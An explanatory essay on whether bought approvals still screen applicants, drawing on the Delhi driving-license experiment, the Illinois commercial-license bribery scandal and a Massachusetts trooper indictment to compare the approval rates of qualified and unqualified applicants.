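# Do Bought Approvals Still Screen? Field Evidence from Licenses, Inspections, Audits and Hiring

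## What an approval is supposed to screen, and how a bought one can be tested

An approval is the consent that a law or rule requires before someone may drive a car, occupy a building, run a factory or take up a public post. The approver is the official, inspector, auditor or reviewer who gives or withholds that consent. Approvers exist because the people who bear the risk can rarely check for themselves. A pedestrian cannot examine every driver, and a tenant cannot look inside the columns of an apartment block. The approver checks once for everyone else, and the license or certificate shows them the result.

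An approval is bought when the applicant gets it by giving the approver a payment or favor, directly or through a go-between. On paper it looks the same as an honest one. It may still carry some information, for instance if the approver takes money from everyone but turns away the worst cases, or it may carry none. Economists have spent about twenty years trying to find out which, and most of the difficulty is in measurement.

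### Two rates

Screening means approving qualified applicants more often than unqualified ones, so measuring it requires the approval rate for each group. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, built a model of decision making on these two rates. In their model, a decision maker in an organization accepts a good project with probability p1 and a bad one with probability p2, and filtering takes place only if p2 is lower than p1. Since nobody judges perfectly, p1 is below 1 and p2 is above 0. An approver can therefore refuse someone who qualifies or make a false approval, which means passing an applicant, car, plant or building that does not meet the standard.

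Suppose 100 people apply for a driving license, of whom 60 can drive and 40 cannot. The numbers below are invented.

| | Approved, of 60 who can drive | Approved, of 40 who cannot | Total approved | False approvals as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full screening | 60 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 60 | 0% |
| Partial screening | 54 (90%) | 12 (30%) | 66 | 18% |
| No screening | 48 (80%) | 32 (80%) | 80 | 40% |

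The office in the bottom row still refuses 20 people, which may make it look strict to those waiting in line, but 40% of its license holders cannot drive, the same share as among applicants. Its refusals take up applicants' time without protecting anyone.

The total approval rate does not show how well an office screens. An office that approves 90 of 100 applicants may be screening perfectly, if those 90 can drive, or it may be approving nine forms in ten without reading them. The share of false approvals among license holders is a better clue, but it can also mislead unless we know how many applicants were qualified. Suppose only 20 of 100 applicants in a town can drive. An examiner who passes 18 of those 20 and 12 of the other 80 will produce 30 license holders, 40% of whom cannot drive. This examiner stops 85% of unqualified applicants, yet the share of false approvals is the same as in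 the bottom row of the table.

The ratio of the two approval rates, p1/p2, measures how much an approval reveals about an applicant. The odds that an approved applicant is qualified equal the odds among all applicants multiplied by this ratio. In the table's partial screening case, the odds among all applicants are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the ratio is 0.9/0.3, or 3. The odds after approval are therefore 4.5, or 54 to 12. If the ratio is 1, approval screens no better than a lottery. The ratio can fall below 1 if applicants who cannot drive pay for a guaranteed pass while those who can drive take a test that the examiner grades arbitrarily.

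The same arithmetic applies to second signatures. If two approvers judge independently and both must agree, each rate is squared. Two approvers of the partial kind pass 81% of the qualified and 9% of the unqualified, so the ratio rises from 3 to 9. But they also wrongly refuse 19% of good applicants instead of 10%, a trade-off that Sah and Stiglitz also studied for committees in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988). Two approvers who each pass 80% of applicants, qualified or not, together pass 64% of both groups, and the ratio stays at 1. Sah and Stiglitz show that enough fallible reviewers, suitably arranged, can approach perfect screening, provided their decisions are not random or worse than random. They considered honest mistakes and left incentives aside, but a bribe matters in their framework because it can make a reviewer's decisions random or worse.

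### Paying to skip the line and paying to skip the test

Some payments only shorten the wait. An applicant who meets every requirement pays to have the file moved to the top of the pile, and the approval rates for qualified and unqualified applicants don't change. Other payments remove the test, so the approval rate for unqualified applicants who pay rises toward the rate for qualified ones.

Kaushik Basu, then chief economic adviser to India's finance ministry, drew a related distinction between bribes for what people are legally entitled to and bribes for what they are not. Basu (2011), in *Why, for a Class of Bribes, the Act of Giving a Bribe*, called the first kind "harassment bribes", such as the money someone must pay to get a tax refund that an officer is withholding. *Legalization of Bribe Giving when Bribe Type Is Endogenous* applies the term to approvals, where a harassment bribe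 is one paid for a project that already complies with the law. American law draws a similar distinction. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which forbids bribing foreign officials, exempts small payments that speed up "routine governmental action". The law firm Willkie explains that a discretionary decision does not count as routine, but its examples of routine action include obtaining permits and licenses to do business. That is a little awkward, since issuing a license is routine only after somebody has decided that the applicant qualifies.

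Economists disagreed about which kind of payment is typical because they disagreed about what bribes get around. In the 1960s, Nathaniel Leff, Samuel Huntington and others saw bribes as grease for a bureaucracy full of pointless delay. Gunnar Myrdal, and later Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, suspected officials of creating the delay in order to sell relief from it. *Does Corruption Produce Unsafe Drivers?* (Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues, 2006) shifts the debate to particular rules, and to whether bribes get around rules that hardly matter, such as who is next in line, or rules that protect other people.

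Surveys of firms cast doubt even on the grease theory's claim that bribes speed up approvals. Kaufmann and Wei (1999), in *Does "Grease Money" Speed Up the Wheels of Commerce?*, found that firms paying more in bribes spent more management time with officials. Freund, Hallward-Driemeier and Rijkers, in *Deals and Delays*, compared waiting times in the World Bank's surveys of businesses. Firms that faced a demand for a bribe waited about 1.5 times as long for a construction permit, an operating license or an electrical connection as firms that did not. The pattern held across different applications by the same firm, so pessimistic managers or complicated businesses are less likely to explain it. The study could not establish that the demands caused the delays, since a long wait may itself lead to a demand. Waiting times also do not show whether anyone carried out the inspection.

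A bought approval could also screen by price. If an approver charges the unqualified much more, some of them will give up or find it cheaper to comply. Olken and Pande (2012) point out in *Corruption in Developing Countries* that an officer who takes the same bribe from everyone, guilty or not, reduces the extra cost of breaking the law to zero. They describe a study of trucks in the Indonesian province of Aceh that comes close to this. The law there required weigh stations to ticket any truck more than 5% over the limit and make it unload the excess. Virtually no driver got a ticket, and almost all paid a bribe instead. Heavier trucks paid only slightly more, and trucks within the limit had to pay too. Of all the trucks, 42% were more than 50% overweight. One test of any market in approvals is therefore whether the price rises with the defect.

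### Bribes, conflicts of interest and favors

Being paid to approve is only one reason an approver might say yes too easily, and the evidence for it differs from the evidence for the other reasons.

Proving a bribe requires showing that somebody gave the approver something of value in return for consent. A conflict of interest is a stake in saying yes, and it can exist without any exchange. An auditor whom the factory chooses and pays has a lawful, open conflict of interest from the start, but may still write an honest report. A favor or a patronage tie (a personal bond between a junior official and a superior, such as a shared hometown) may involve no money. Instead, one person gives the other protection, a promotion, or just the expectation of help some day, and neither needs to mention it.

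Fazekas and Ferrali (2023), in *Advances in measuring corruption and agenda for the future*, complain that many measures confuse corruption with its causes, for example by recording the rules on conflicts of interest instead of corrupt acts. They note that data on political appointments usually give only indirect evidence of a corrupt motive. Corruption and its causes are easy to confuse because their results can look alike. In a study of Pakistani bank lending that Olken and Pande review, firms with a politician on the board received 45% larger loans from government banks although they defaulted 50% more often. Private banks showed no such bias. The government banks' screening had clearly failed for these borrowers, and political connection is a plausible reason. But having a politician on the board is evidence of a tie and doesn't prove that a loan officer took a bribe.

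The two rates are useful because they leave out motive. They apply to a bribed examiner, an auditor afraid of losing a client and an inspector who owes a superior a favor. But equal rates do not prove that anyone paid, since a lazy or badly trained approver can produce them without a bribe.

### Why the evidence is thin, and what there is

Bought approvals are hard to test because neither side will talk. Basu observed that once a bribe is paid, both giver and taker have reason to hide it, because India's anticorruption act of 1988, as it then stood, threatened both with six months to five years in prison. He proposed making it legal to give a harassment bribe, so that givers would have a reason to report takers. He conceded that this would do little about go-betweens, who need the trust of the officials they pay week after week. Go-betweens also hide the transaction from researchers. Bertrand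 and colleagues found no direct bribes in Delhi, because the money went to licensing agents, who are private go-betweens that obtain licenses for a fee.

Another factor is verifiability, or how easily a superior or outsider can later check whether the approver followed a rule. A supervisor can check an applicant's age against a birth certificate but, as Bertrand and colleagues remark, cannot cross-check the ability to drive before there has been an accident. Approvals tend to exist where quality is hard to see, which also makes false approvals hard to catch.

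Asking the public is not a reliable test either. A study of village roads in Indonesia that Olken and Pande discuss compared residents' suspicions with engineers' estimates of how much money was missing. A 10% rise in the missing amount made a villager only 0.8% more likely to report any corruption. Residents were fairly good at spotting inflated prices but poor at spotting missing rock and gravel, so officials did most of their stealing there. That leaves four kinds of evidence.

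An **independent retest** is a second measurement of the same person or thing by someone with no stake in the result, such as the surprise road test that followed licensing in the Delhi experiment. The Indonesian road study shows how much care a good retest takes. Engineers dug core samples, surveyed local prices and asked what workers had earned. Because some material is always lost in construction, the researcher also built small test roads where he knew nobody had stolen anything, and calibrated the measure to show zero loss on them. On the real roads, about 24% of the cost was missing. A sound retest is the most direct proof that an approval was false, but it cannot show why the approver said yes, and a driver may have improved, or a car worn out, since the first test. If the retester sees only approved applicants, the results fill in only the last column of the table above. Working out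 both rates also requires information about the people who failed or the number of unqualified people who applied.

**Statistical traces in official records.** Researchers look for figures that honest work would be unlikely to produce, such as a near-zero failure rate at a car inspection station, or for two records of the same thing that disagree. One well-known study compared Hong Kong's reported exports to China with China's reported imports from Hong Kong, and found that more goods were missing from China's figures where the tax was higher. This method can cover every approval in a city or country at low cost, including those that nobody suspected. But suspicious figures can have innocent explanations. Fazekas and Ferrali give the example of subsidized rice that never reaches households, which may have been stolen or may have rotted in a warehouse. They add that combining several independent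 warning signs reduces false alarms. Even so, a pattern across thousands of records is much better evidence about a system than about any one approver in it.

**Damage that a shock reveals later.** Researchers have used building collapses in earthquakes to test approvals, because an earthquake shakes every building in a district at once and officials can't choose which ones are spared. But strong enough shaking brings down buildings that met the code, and weak shaking leaves bad ones standing, so collapse counts are informative only when the buildings compared stood on similar ground and went through similar shaking. An owner may also have added a floor or knocked out a wall in the years since the approval. A collapse on its own therefore proves neither a false approval nor a bribe.

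**Court records** are the only source that regularly establishes that a bribe was paid. Fazekas and Ferrali say that measures based on law enforcement produce few false positives, because courts apply a legal definition and require proof. But the records are biased by which cases reach court. A case needs a tip and a prosecutor who thinks it winnable, and charges against powerful people sometimes wait until they have lost office. US federal convictions, available as a series from 1986, mostly concern low-level officials and correlate only weakly with survey results. Prosecutors may also settle for an easier charge, such as tax evasion, so the bribe is not counted.

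Selection affects the other methods too, and Olken and Pande warn that it can bias results in either direction, since the most corrupt places may disclose the least while researchers look where they expect to find corruption. Court records have a further limit, because proving that a bribe was paid doesn't measure how well the approval screened applicants. A judge can convict an examiner of selling licenses without deciding how many of the buyers could drive.

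## Driving licenses in Delhi

Between October 2004 and April 2005, researchers followed 822 men in Delhi who wanted a license to drive a car, and gave those who got one a surprise driving test. Bertrand and colleagues reported the results in a 2006 working paper. Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues published a revised analysis, *Obtaining a Driver's License in India*, in 2007. Olken's *Corruption Lecture* reproduces its main tables. The 2006 and 2007 versions count slightly different sets of men, so some of their figures differ.

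Besides retesting license holders, the team randomly varied how badly applicants wanted the license and how well they could drive. The results can therefore show which of the two the licensing office responded to.

### The experiment

An applicant in Delhi first needed a learner's license. He took proof of age, proof of residence, a photograph and a medical certificate to his regional transport office, paid 360 rupees (about $8), and took a color blindness test and a 20-question multiple-choice test on road rules. He could apply for the permanent license 30 to 180 days later. This cost another 90 rupees and required a road test at the office, which was the only check of his ability to drive. If he failed, he had to wait seven days before trying again.

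The International Finance Corporation, the arm of the World Bank that invests in private companies, ran and funded the study. Its recruiters stood outside four of Delhi's nine transport offices and approached men who had never held a license. The team randomly assigned the volunteers to three groups. The 202 men in the comparison group only had to get a license and come back for an interview. The 295 in the bonus group were offered an extra Rs2,000, roughly a third of what an employed participant earned in a month, if they got the permanent license within about a month of the learner's license. That deadline was a day or two beyond the legal minimum wait. The 325 in the lesson group could take up to 15 free half-hour driving lessons, starting immediately. Every participant received Rs200 at the start and was promised Rs800 for completing the study.

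If the transport office screened applicants, the lessons should have helped men get licenses, and the bonus should have helped only those who learned to drive to win it. If bribes only sped up licensing, men offered the bonus should have got their licenses sooner but driven about as well as other license holders, and most should have been able to drive. If the office sold the license itself, the bonus should have produced more license holders who could not drive.

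Examiners from an accredited driving school gave the surprise test without knowing which group a man belonged to. They began with oral questions, asking him to tell the accelerator from the brake, point out the clutch and describe the gears. Anyone who got one of these wrong failed automatically and did not drive. The examiners scored the rest on starting the car, changing gear, signaling, turning and parking. The study's main failure rates count only the automatic failures, so a man who answered the oral questions correctly but drove badly counts as a pass.

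### Who got a license, and who could drive

In the 2007 article, 48% of the comparison group got a license. The rate was 25 percentage points higher in the bonus group and 15 points higher in the lesson group. The men in the bonus group were also much faster, with 57% getting a license within 32 days, compared with 15% of the comparison group and 10% of the lesson group. The grease theory was right to the extent that people in a hurry got licenses sooner.

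The results of the surprise test count against the theory. In the working paper, Bertrand and colleagues report that 69% of license holders in the bonus group, 61% in the comparison group and 11% in the lesson group failed automatically because they knew too little about a car for an examiner to let them drive it. The gap between the bonus and comparison groups is too small to rule out chance. The comparison group's figure is arguably more alarming, since nobody had given those men a reason to rush.

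Multiplying each group's license rate by its failure rate estimates the share of its members who got a license but could not drive. The article also reports a direct measure of this share, and the two figures are close.

| Group | Got a license (2007 article) | License holders who failed the surprise test (2006 working paper) | Licensed but unable to drive, by multiplication | Same share, measured directly (2007 article) |
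|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 48% | 61% | 29% | 29% |
| Bonus | 73% | 69% | 50% | 47% |
| Lesson | 63% | 11% | 7% | 7% |

Of the 25 extra licenses that the bonus produced per 100 men, about 18 went to men who could not drive. The mix of license holders hardly changed, however. Dividing the article's direct shares by its license rates shows that about 60% of license holders in the comparison group could not drive, compared with 64% in the bonus group. The bonus therefore led more men to get licenses in a way that was already available without it.

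In the article, 52% of the men in the bonus group got a license without anyone having taught them to drive, compared with 23% of the comparison group, so the bonus group did not earn its licenses by practicing harder.

The lesson group's 15-point gain may not be evidence of screening, because some men in every group never applied and lessons may have encouraged more of them to try. The gain is also larger than any from lessons in the working paper. There, 70% of the lesson group tried to get a learner's license, compared with 63% of the comparison group and 84% of the bonus group. Among men who had tried and whom the team could still trace, lessons raised the license rate by only 5 points, which could be chance, while the bonus raised it by 17. In both versions of the figures, the cash bonus raised the license rate more than driving lessons did.

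### What the licensing agents sold

About three-quarters of the comparison men who got a license had hired a licensing agent. These go-betweens were technically illegal but easy to find. According to the working paper, agents had approached 86% of the men who got a license, and the average license holder had heard from 2.7 of them. In another Indian city, one of the researchers asked a rickshaw driver to take her where she could get a driving license, and he took her to an agent instead of the transport office.

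Licensing agents sold convenience, among other things. Bertrand and colleagues compared license holders in the comparison group who had hired an agent with those who had not. The clients spent about three hours at the transport office instead of five, and dealt with four officials instead of eight. But only 12% of them took the official road test, compared with 94% of the men who went alone. On the surprise test, 69% of the clients failed automatically, compared with 31% of the others.

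Clients also seem to have been paying for more than saved time. The researchers estimated that a licensing agent saved an applicant about two hours, worth some Rs80 at the sample's average wage, yet people paid around Rs600. Learning to drive would have cost about Rs1,800, counting Rs1,000 in fees and about 20 hours of the applicant's time, worth Rs800. For anyone who placed no value on driving well, hiring an agent to avoid the test would have been cheaper than preparing for it.

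These comparisons are weakened because the men chose for themselves whether to hire a licensing agent. Those who could not drive had the most reason to hire one, and that alone would make agents' clients worse drivers on average. The numbers are also small. Of the 74 license holders in the comparison group who returned for the final session, only about 16 had not used an agent, so the 94% is about 15 men.

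Offering a bonus at random at least partly avoids the problem of self-selection. The bonus raised the share of men who hired a licensing agent from 39% to 58%, and the share who both hired one and got a license by 21 percentage points. The share who were licensed but unable to drive rose by almost as much, 18 points, and differences in skill between the groups cannot easily explain that rise. Olken concludes that almost all of the change in the bonus group came from using licensing agents.

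The bonus group also spent more, an average of about Rs517 above the official fees, compared with Rs338 in each of the other two groups. These averages include men who never got a license. The difference mostly reflects more men hiring agents, not the higher price for urgent customers that some theories of bribery predict. Dividing the average payment to licensing agents by the share of men who hired one gives roughly Rs800 per client in both the bonus and comparison groups. In the working paper, license holders in these two groups also spent almost exactly the same in total, about Rs1,130, or two and a half times the official cost.

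### The test for those who did not pay

If the Delhi system had honestly tested applicants who did not use a licensing agent, it would still have screened some drivers. Applicants who paid an agent would have avoided the test, but the others would have had to show that they could drive.

Bertrand and colleagues looked at license holders who had started the process alone and had taken the official road test. They counted a man as successful if he took the test only once and did not use a licensing agent afterward. The success rate was 65% in the comparison group, 67% in the bonus group and 68% in the lesson group. But these men's driving skill differed a great deal between groups. On the surprise test, 35% of the comparison men, 44% of the bonus men and 12% of the lesson men failed automatically.

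The researchers then sorted the men by their results on the surprise test, regardless of group. Of those who failed it, 74% had passed the official test at the first attempt, compared with 65% of those who passed it. *Corruption*, a later review by Abhijit Banerjee and two of the study's researchers (Banerjee, Hanna and Mullainathan, 2012), gives the second figure as 62%, citing the published article. With either figure, the ratio of the second approval rate to the first is slightly below 1, so the official test screened no better than a lottery.

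The nine-point gap in favor of bad drivers could easily be chance, because the groups were small. The percentages in the working paper imply that about 35 of these men had failed the surprise test and about 100 had passed it. Even so, the official test is unlikely to have screened well, because good drivers would then have passed it far more often than bad ones.

A subtler problem is that the comparison includes only men who eventually got a license. It leaves out bad drivers who failed the official test and gave up. If there were many of them, the true pass rate for bad drivers was below 74%. There is little evidence on these men. Of the 71 who had a learner's license but no permanent one by the end of the study, 26 came back for the surprise test. In the lesson group, 26% of those who came back failed automatically, compared with 11% of license holders. The difference could reflect some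 real screening, but the 26% figure is based on only 19 men.

Some examiners on the official route were probably honest. Banerjee and colleagues see a sign of this in the fact that men in the lesson group were more likely to get a license by passing the test. They also mention that some applicants shopped around among officials, and a good driver would have had reason to keep looking until he found an honest one. Even so, they conclude that the testing did no direct screening.

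A license earned through the official test was still a somewhat better sign of skill than one bought from a licensing agent, with failure rates of 31% and 69% respectively. The difference arose because men who could drive were more willing to take the official test. Examiners passed about two-thirds of those who took it, whether or not they could drive. Nobody could tell from the license whether its holder had earned it through the test or bought it from an agent.

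### Why fail people who can drive?

Bertrand and colleagues interpret the arbitrary failures as a way for officials to extract payment. If good driving guaranteed a pass, competent applicants would have no reason to pay anyone, and some of the others would take lessons instead. Officials failed about a third of test takers regardless of skill, so anyone who took the test without paying risked failing. Myrdal, Shleifer and Vishny had suspected that bureaucracies in general behave this way.

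A man in the bonus group who failed once had to wait seven days to try again, and so missed the deadline for his Rs2,000 bonus. A one-in-three chance of losing the bonus is an expected loss of about Rs670. In the working paper's comparison group, using a licensing agent added about Rs720 to the total cost of a license. The two sums are nearly equal before counting the hours saved, so it is not surprising that two-thirds of the bonus men who used an agent did so from the start, compared with 45% in the comparison group.

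Many others started without a licensing agent but later hired one. Among men in the comparison group who started alone and eventually got a license, 67% made this switch, as did 44% of the equivalent men in the lesson group, most of whom could drive. When asked why, 42% of the switchers in the lesson group said they had failed the written or road test, compared with 13% in the comparison group. If switching had been mainly a way for bad drivers to avoid a fair test, one would expect the better-trained group to mention failure less often.

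The researchers did not think laziness explained the examiners' behavior, for two reasons. Examiners who wanted to avoid work would have skipped the tests of people who came alone, but they skipped the tests of people who paid. And when they did run a test, they ignored how well the applicant drove, even though noticing would have taken little extra effort once they were in the car.

An examiner who fails a good driver earns nothing directly if the driver then hires a licensing agent who works with another official, so it is harder to explain why any single official would do it. The working paper describes arbitrary failure as a public good among officials, since each gains when the others fail people at random. That suggests officials collude, or at least care about their colleagues' income, but the study has no direct evidence of how they shared the money.

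Banerjee and colleagues tried to fit the case into a general model of an official who allocates slots, here licenses. In the model, licensing a good driver benefits society and licensing a bad one harms it. Applicants know which type they are, but the official can find out only by testing them. A good driver who wants to pass always does, while a bad driver becomes more likely to fail as the test gets longer. Officials differ in how reluctant they are to break the rules, whether from fear of punishment or a bad conscience. The less reluctant sell licenses, and the more reluctant test honestly.

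In this model, the people society wants to refuse a driving license may be willing to pay the most for one, because they cannot count on passing the test. The official's interest is therefore opposed to the public's. Olken contrasts this with road contracts, where the most efficient builder can also afford the largest bribe, so a price can select good candidates. The model predicts that if all applicants want a license more, as the men in the bonus group did, more officials will find it worthwhile to sell, testing will fall, prices will rise and the average license holder will drive worse. Banerjee and colleagues consider the results a good match, but the match on price is weaker, since clients in the two groups seem to have paid about the same.

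The model has more trouble explaining the pointless tests. It explains them only if applicants cannot afford to pay what the license is worth to them. Otherwise the official would do better to skip the test and charge more. The chapter calls this explanation doubtful, even for Delhi's poor, because only about $25 was at stake. It suggests instead that applicants overestimated their chances on the official route, and that officials used failed tests to show them how things really worked because they could not safely explain it. The working paper's account differs in its details, but in both the test serves to send applicants to a licensing agent.

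Licensing agents benefited from applicants' ignorance of the process. Before they began, the men expected to make almost seven trips to the transport office, but the men in the comparison group who got a license made only two or three. About 30% of those who switched to an agent said they had found the process confusing. Banerjee and colleagues add that the rules were surprisingly hard to find out and changed from time to time. They raise the possibility that officials made the rules complicated on purpose.

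### What money could not easily buy

After the main study, the team audited the licensing agents. Six actors, all college-aged men of similar build and dress, approached 224 agents and asked for help. Each day an actor received one of six scripts at random. In the basic version he had all his papers and could drive. In the others he lacked one of the requirements, and he noted whether the agent would take him on and at what price.

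The results below are from the 2007 article's table, as Olken reproduces it.

| The actor's story | Licensing agents willing to help | Average final price |
|---|---|---|
| Has all papers and can drive | 100% | Rs1,278 |
| Cannot drive and has no time to learn | 100% | Rs1,341 |
| Has no proof of age | 79% | Rs1,607 |
| Has no proof of residence | 50% | Rs2,563 |
| Needs the license in under 30 days | 8% | Rs2,133 |
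| Cannot come back to the transport office | 5% | Rs1,595 |

Every licensing agent offered to help the man who could not drive, and on average asked Rs63 more than for a qualified driver, a difference of about 5% that could be due to chance. This market therefore fails the test of whether the price rises with the defect, at least for inability to drive, the defect that matters to other people on the road. Bad drivers faced no clear surcharge that might have deterred them or made lessons look cheaper by comparison.

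A man without proof of residence was refused half the time and otherwise was quoted twice the normal price. Almost nobody would shorten the 30-day wait or excuse an applicant from appearing in person. Each script was used in about 38 conversations. The average prices in the last two rows come from only two or three quotes each, but the refusal rates are clear enough.

The actors received offers but did not go on to collect any licenses, so an agent might have promised more than he could deliver. That is unlikely for driving ability, because many men in the main experiment who could not drive did get their licenses through agents.

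Bertrand and colleagues attribute the pattern to how easily a superior can check whether an official followed each rule. An official who waives a document or shortens the wait leaves evidence in the file, while one who waives the road test leaves almost none. Personal attendance was probably hard to waive for a similar reason, since the applicant had to hand in forms and be photographed at the office.

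The office thus enforced proof of address and the 30-day wait but let applicants pay to get around the requirement that they be able to drive. Banerjee and colleagues remark that the enforced rules matter much less than being able to drive, especially as people in India do not always accept a driving license as identification.

Superiors' ability to check the paperwork can explain the refusals only if the superiors were not fully part of the scheme. If they had been sharing all the proceeds, officials could have sold exemptions from the paperwork too. The working paper therefore treats the refusals as evidence that officials and their superiors did not fully collude. The premium charged for missing papers suggests that the superiors' checks worked partly by raising the price of a license, which some applicants could still pay.

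The explanation fits all six scripts, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results. They did not test it by making a rule easier or harder to check and measuring how the price of getting around it changed. The rules also differed in other ways. For example, officials may have feared heavier penalties for a forged address than for a generous road test. Researchers could test the explanation better by recording road tests at randomly chosen offices and checking whether licensing agents there began to turn away people who could not drive.

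### How far the results reach

The study included only men, because every woman in a pilot had dropped out. The participants' average age was 24, and nearly half were students. They had also agreed to take part in a paid study, and according to the working paper, even the comparison group's payments may have made its members more willing to spend money on a license. This affects how well the 61% failure rate describes ordinary applicants in Delhi, but not the differences between the three groups, which all received the same basic payment.

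Dropouts are a more serious threat to the differences between groups. The team lost track of 13% of the comparison group and 15% of the lesson group, but only 4% of the bonus group, whose members had more money to collect. Some of the missing men may have had licenses. If every missing man in the comparison group had one and no missing man in the bonus group did, the comparison group's license rate in the working paper would rise from 39% to about 52%, still well below the bonus group's 65%. Under the same assumption, the lesson group's rate would be 63%, so the bonus group's lead over it is less secure.

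A cautious count treats men as licensed only if they took the final surprise test as license holders. The shares who were licensed but unable to drive then fall to about 22% of the comparison group, 44% of the bonus group and 5% of the lesson group. The gap between the comparison and bonus groups is still 22 points.

The team retested mostly license holders, so its data don't show the two approval rates for the transport offices as a whole. The study's closest evidence is its comparison of first attempts at the official test, which has the gaps already described.

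In the working paper, only 7 men, or 2% of those with a license, said they had bribed an official directly. Embarrassment is probably not the whole reason, because participants talked freely about bribes. Asked what they would do if a policeman caught them driving without a license and offered a Rs500 fine or a Rs300 bribe, 61% chose the bribe. It seems more likely that officials preferred to deal through licensing agents, who were less likely than an angry applicant to report them. In 81% of the audit conversations, the agent told the actor that he would take care of any bribes. The researchers never saw such a payment, so the evidence that officials profited is indirect, but this does not weaken the evidence that they failed to apply the road test.

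According to the working paper, a man who buys a license may still learn to drive before he takes a car out, for his own sake. But the city could no longer require him to, so he could choose the level of skill that suited him and ignore the risk to others. The researchers had no crash records to measure the harm, and the evidence on crashes by people with bought licenses comes from the United States.

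## Commercial driving licenses in Illinois and Massachusetts

Delhi's official road test did not separate good drivers from bad ones, even among men who took it without paying anyone. In the United States, applicants for a truck license normally face a real test, and bought approvals seem to be rare. In the mid-2000s states issued about 40,000 commercial licenses a month, according to the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General. Over five years its investigators had found fraud schemes in 23 states and thousands of licenses obtained through corrupt testing. At that rate, states would have issued 2.4 million licenses in five years, so even 10,000 corrupt ones would make up only about 0.4%. The true share must be somewhat higher, since investigators do not catch everyone.

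Drivers of tractor-trailers, other heavy trucks and school buses need a commercial license. The federal government sets the standard, and the states give the tests. An applicant takes written tests to get a learner's permit, then a skills test in the vehicle.

### How Illinois offices sold truck licenses

In Illinois, an elected secretary of state runs the licensing offices, and George Ryan held that post for most of the 1990s. The fullest account of the license sales under him is *Evaluating Commercial Driver's License Program Vulnerabilities* (2000), a review by the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking.

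Buyers often went through a licensing agent, who might be a driving instructor, the owner of a truck repair shop or a retired employee of the licensing office. At the Melrose Park office, near Chicago, the manager and assistant manager made sure these applicants passed the written tests. At the McCook office, prosecutors said, staff gave groups of test takers the answers in a private area. They also fixed road tests, some of which were taken in state transportation department trucks.

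A learner's permit cost $600, and prosecutors suspected some drivers of paying up to $1,200 for a license. Examiners may have received only a small part of this money. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Former State Licensing Examiner Sentenced in Illinois CDL Case* (2001), Evelyn Huszar, an examiner who pleaded guilty in 2001, had taken hundreds of bribes totaling just over $24,000, which works out to roughly $100 or less per bribe.

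Some of the money went to Ryan's campaign for governor, and employees told FMCSA's reviewers that they thought political fundraising helped their careers. In Delhi, superiors' checks on paperwork kept a few rules in force, but senior officials in Illinois had a reason not to check. FMCSA found no formal program for reviewing the licensing offices and no records of visits by senior managers.

Outsiders uncovered the scheme. In July 1998 an undercover postal inspector paid $600 to Carmen Fajdich, a retired licensing employee, who sent him to the assistant manager at Melrose Park. An FBI agent made a similar purchase in August. Federal prosecutors charged Fajdich and the two managers in September, and the inquiry grew into Operation Safe Road, which involved the FBI, postal and tax investigators, the transportation department's inspector general and the state police.

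The Melrose Park manager admitted taking more than $75,000 and received five months in prison. Marion Seibel, a former manager at McCook, received 18 months after admitting she had fixed the scores of more than 80 applicants for one go-between. By October 2000, prosecutors had charged 39 people and won 28 convictions.

A jury later convicted Ryan, who had since become governor, of racketeering, mail fraud, tax offenses and lying to investigators. Judge Frank Easterbrook (2012), in *George Ryan v. USA*, noted that the trial judge had let jurors convict on mail fraud if Ryan either took bribes or concealed payments that created a conflict of interest, so the mail fraud verdict alone does not show that jurors found he took a bribe. Ryan began serving his sentence in November 2007, according to the U.S. District Court, Northern District of Illinois.

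### The Willis crash

On November 8, 1994, a heavy metal part fell from a truck on an expressway near Milwaukee, Wisconsin. It punctured the gas tank of a van carrying Duane and Janet Willis and six of their nine children. The van exploded, and all six children died. The truck's driver, Ricardo Guzman, had an Illinois license from the McCook office.

The Willis family alleged in a civil suit a year after the crash that Guzman had obtained that license improperly, but prosecutors first tied it to a bribe in September 1999, almost five years after the crash. *Illinois CDL Scandal Tied To Fatal Crash* (1999), in the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, reported their statement that George Velasco, a former manager, had given Guzman a special oral exam. An investigator in the secretary of state's office had already suspected payoffs at McCook and wanted to alert the Wisconsin police. According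 to Heavy Duty Trucking, he said in court documents that his superior, Inspector General Dean Bauer, told him to leave it alone. Prosecutors charged Bauer in 2000 with shutting down the inquiry.

Later that month Gonzalo Mendoza, who worked for a Chicago trucking company, pleaded guilty and admitted arranging automatic passes on written and road tests for more than 80 drivers, including Guzman. Guzman refused to say in court whether he had paid $1,200 for his license, which he had already lost in May 1999 for not taking a retest. The best evidence that Guzman's approval was false is therefore Mendoza's confession.

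It is hard to say whether an honest test would have saved the children. Commercial skills tests include a vehicle inspection, so a driver who had studied for one might have noticed a loose part, though he might also have passed and still missed it.

### Favors in Massachusetts

After a 2002 federal report on license fraud, the association of state motor vehicle administrators built software, under an agreement with FMCSA, to record commercial skills tests and deter cheating. Massachusetts adopted it, but the software still depends on an examiner to enter the scores. It then calculates whether they amount to a pass, and the state's Registry of Motor Vehicles automatically issues licenses to applicants who pass and have met the other requirements.

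The examiners were state police troopers in a unit under Sergeant Gary Cederquist. In January 2024 a grand jury indicted Cederquist, three current or former troopers and two civilians in the U.S. District Court, District of Massachusetts. The indictment, *United States v. Cederquist* (2024), describes a test with demanding official standards. An applicant for a tractor-trailer license needed at least 67 correct answers on the inspection if the vehicle had air brakes, and could make no more than 12 errors in the maneuvers and 30 on the road. Between 41% and 48% of applicants passed each year from 2019 to 2022.

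The troopers' text messages are better evidence than the pass rate that the troopers could recognize a bad driver. They used "golden" for applicants who were to pass however they drove, and they joked about the results. They called one applicant "a mess", and Cederquist wrote that another "should have failed about 10 times already". Unlike Delhi's examiners, who ignored how people drove, the troopers noticed bad driving and still entered a passing score.

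Prosecutors alleged that one golden applicant did only one of the three required maneuvers and another did two. A new driver for a water company did none, and his road test lasted a few minutes and skipped the required highway driving. Cederquist also reported passes for several troopers who had not taken a real test. One was Joel Rogers, who had just joined the licensing unit. According to the indictment, Rogers began testing other people about a week after receiving his own false pass.

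Trooper Calvin Butner seems to have had misgivings about one applicant. He texted Cederquist that sometimes "we should just do what we can but not golden", which would have meant helping weak drivers without guaranteeing a pass. Cederquist replied that he was sure the applicant was doing great, and Butner reported a pass.

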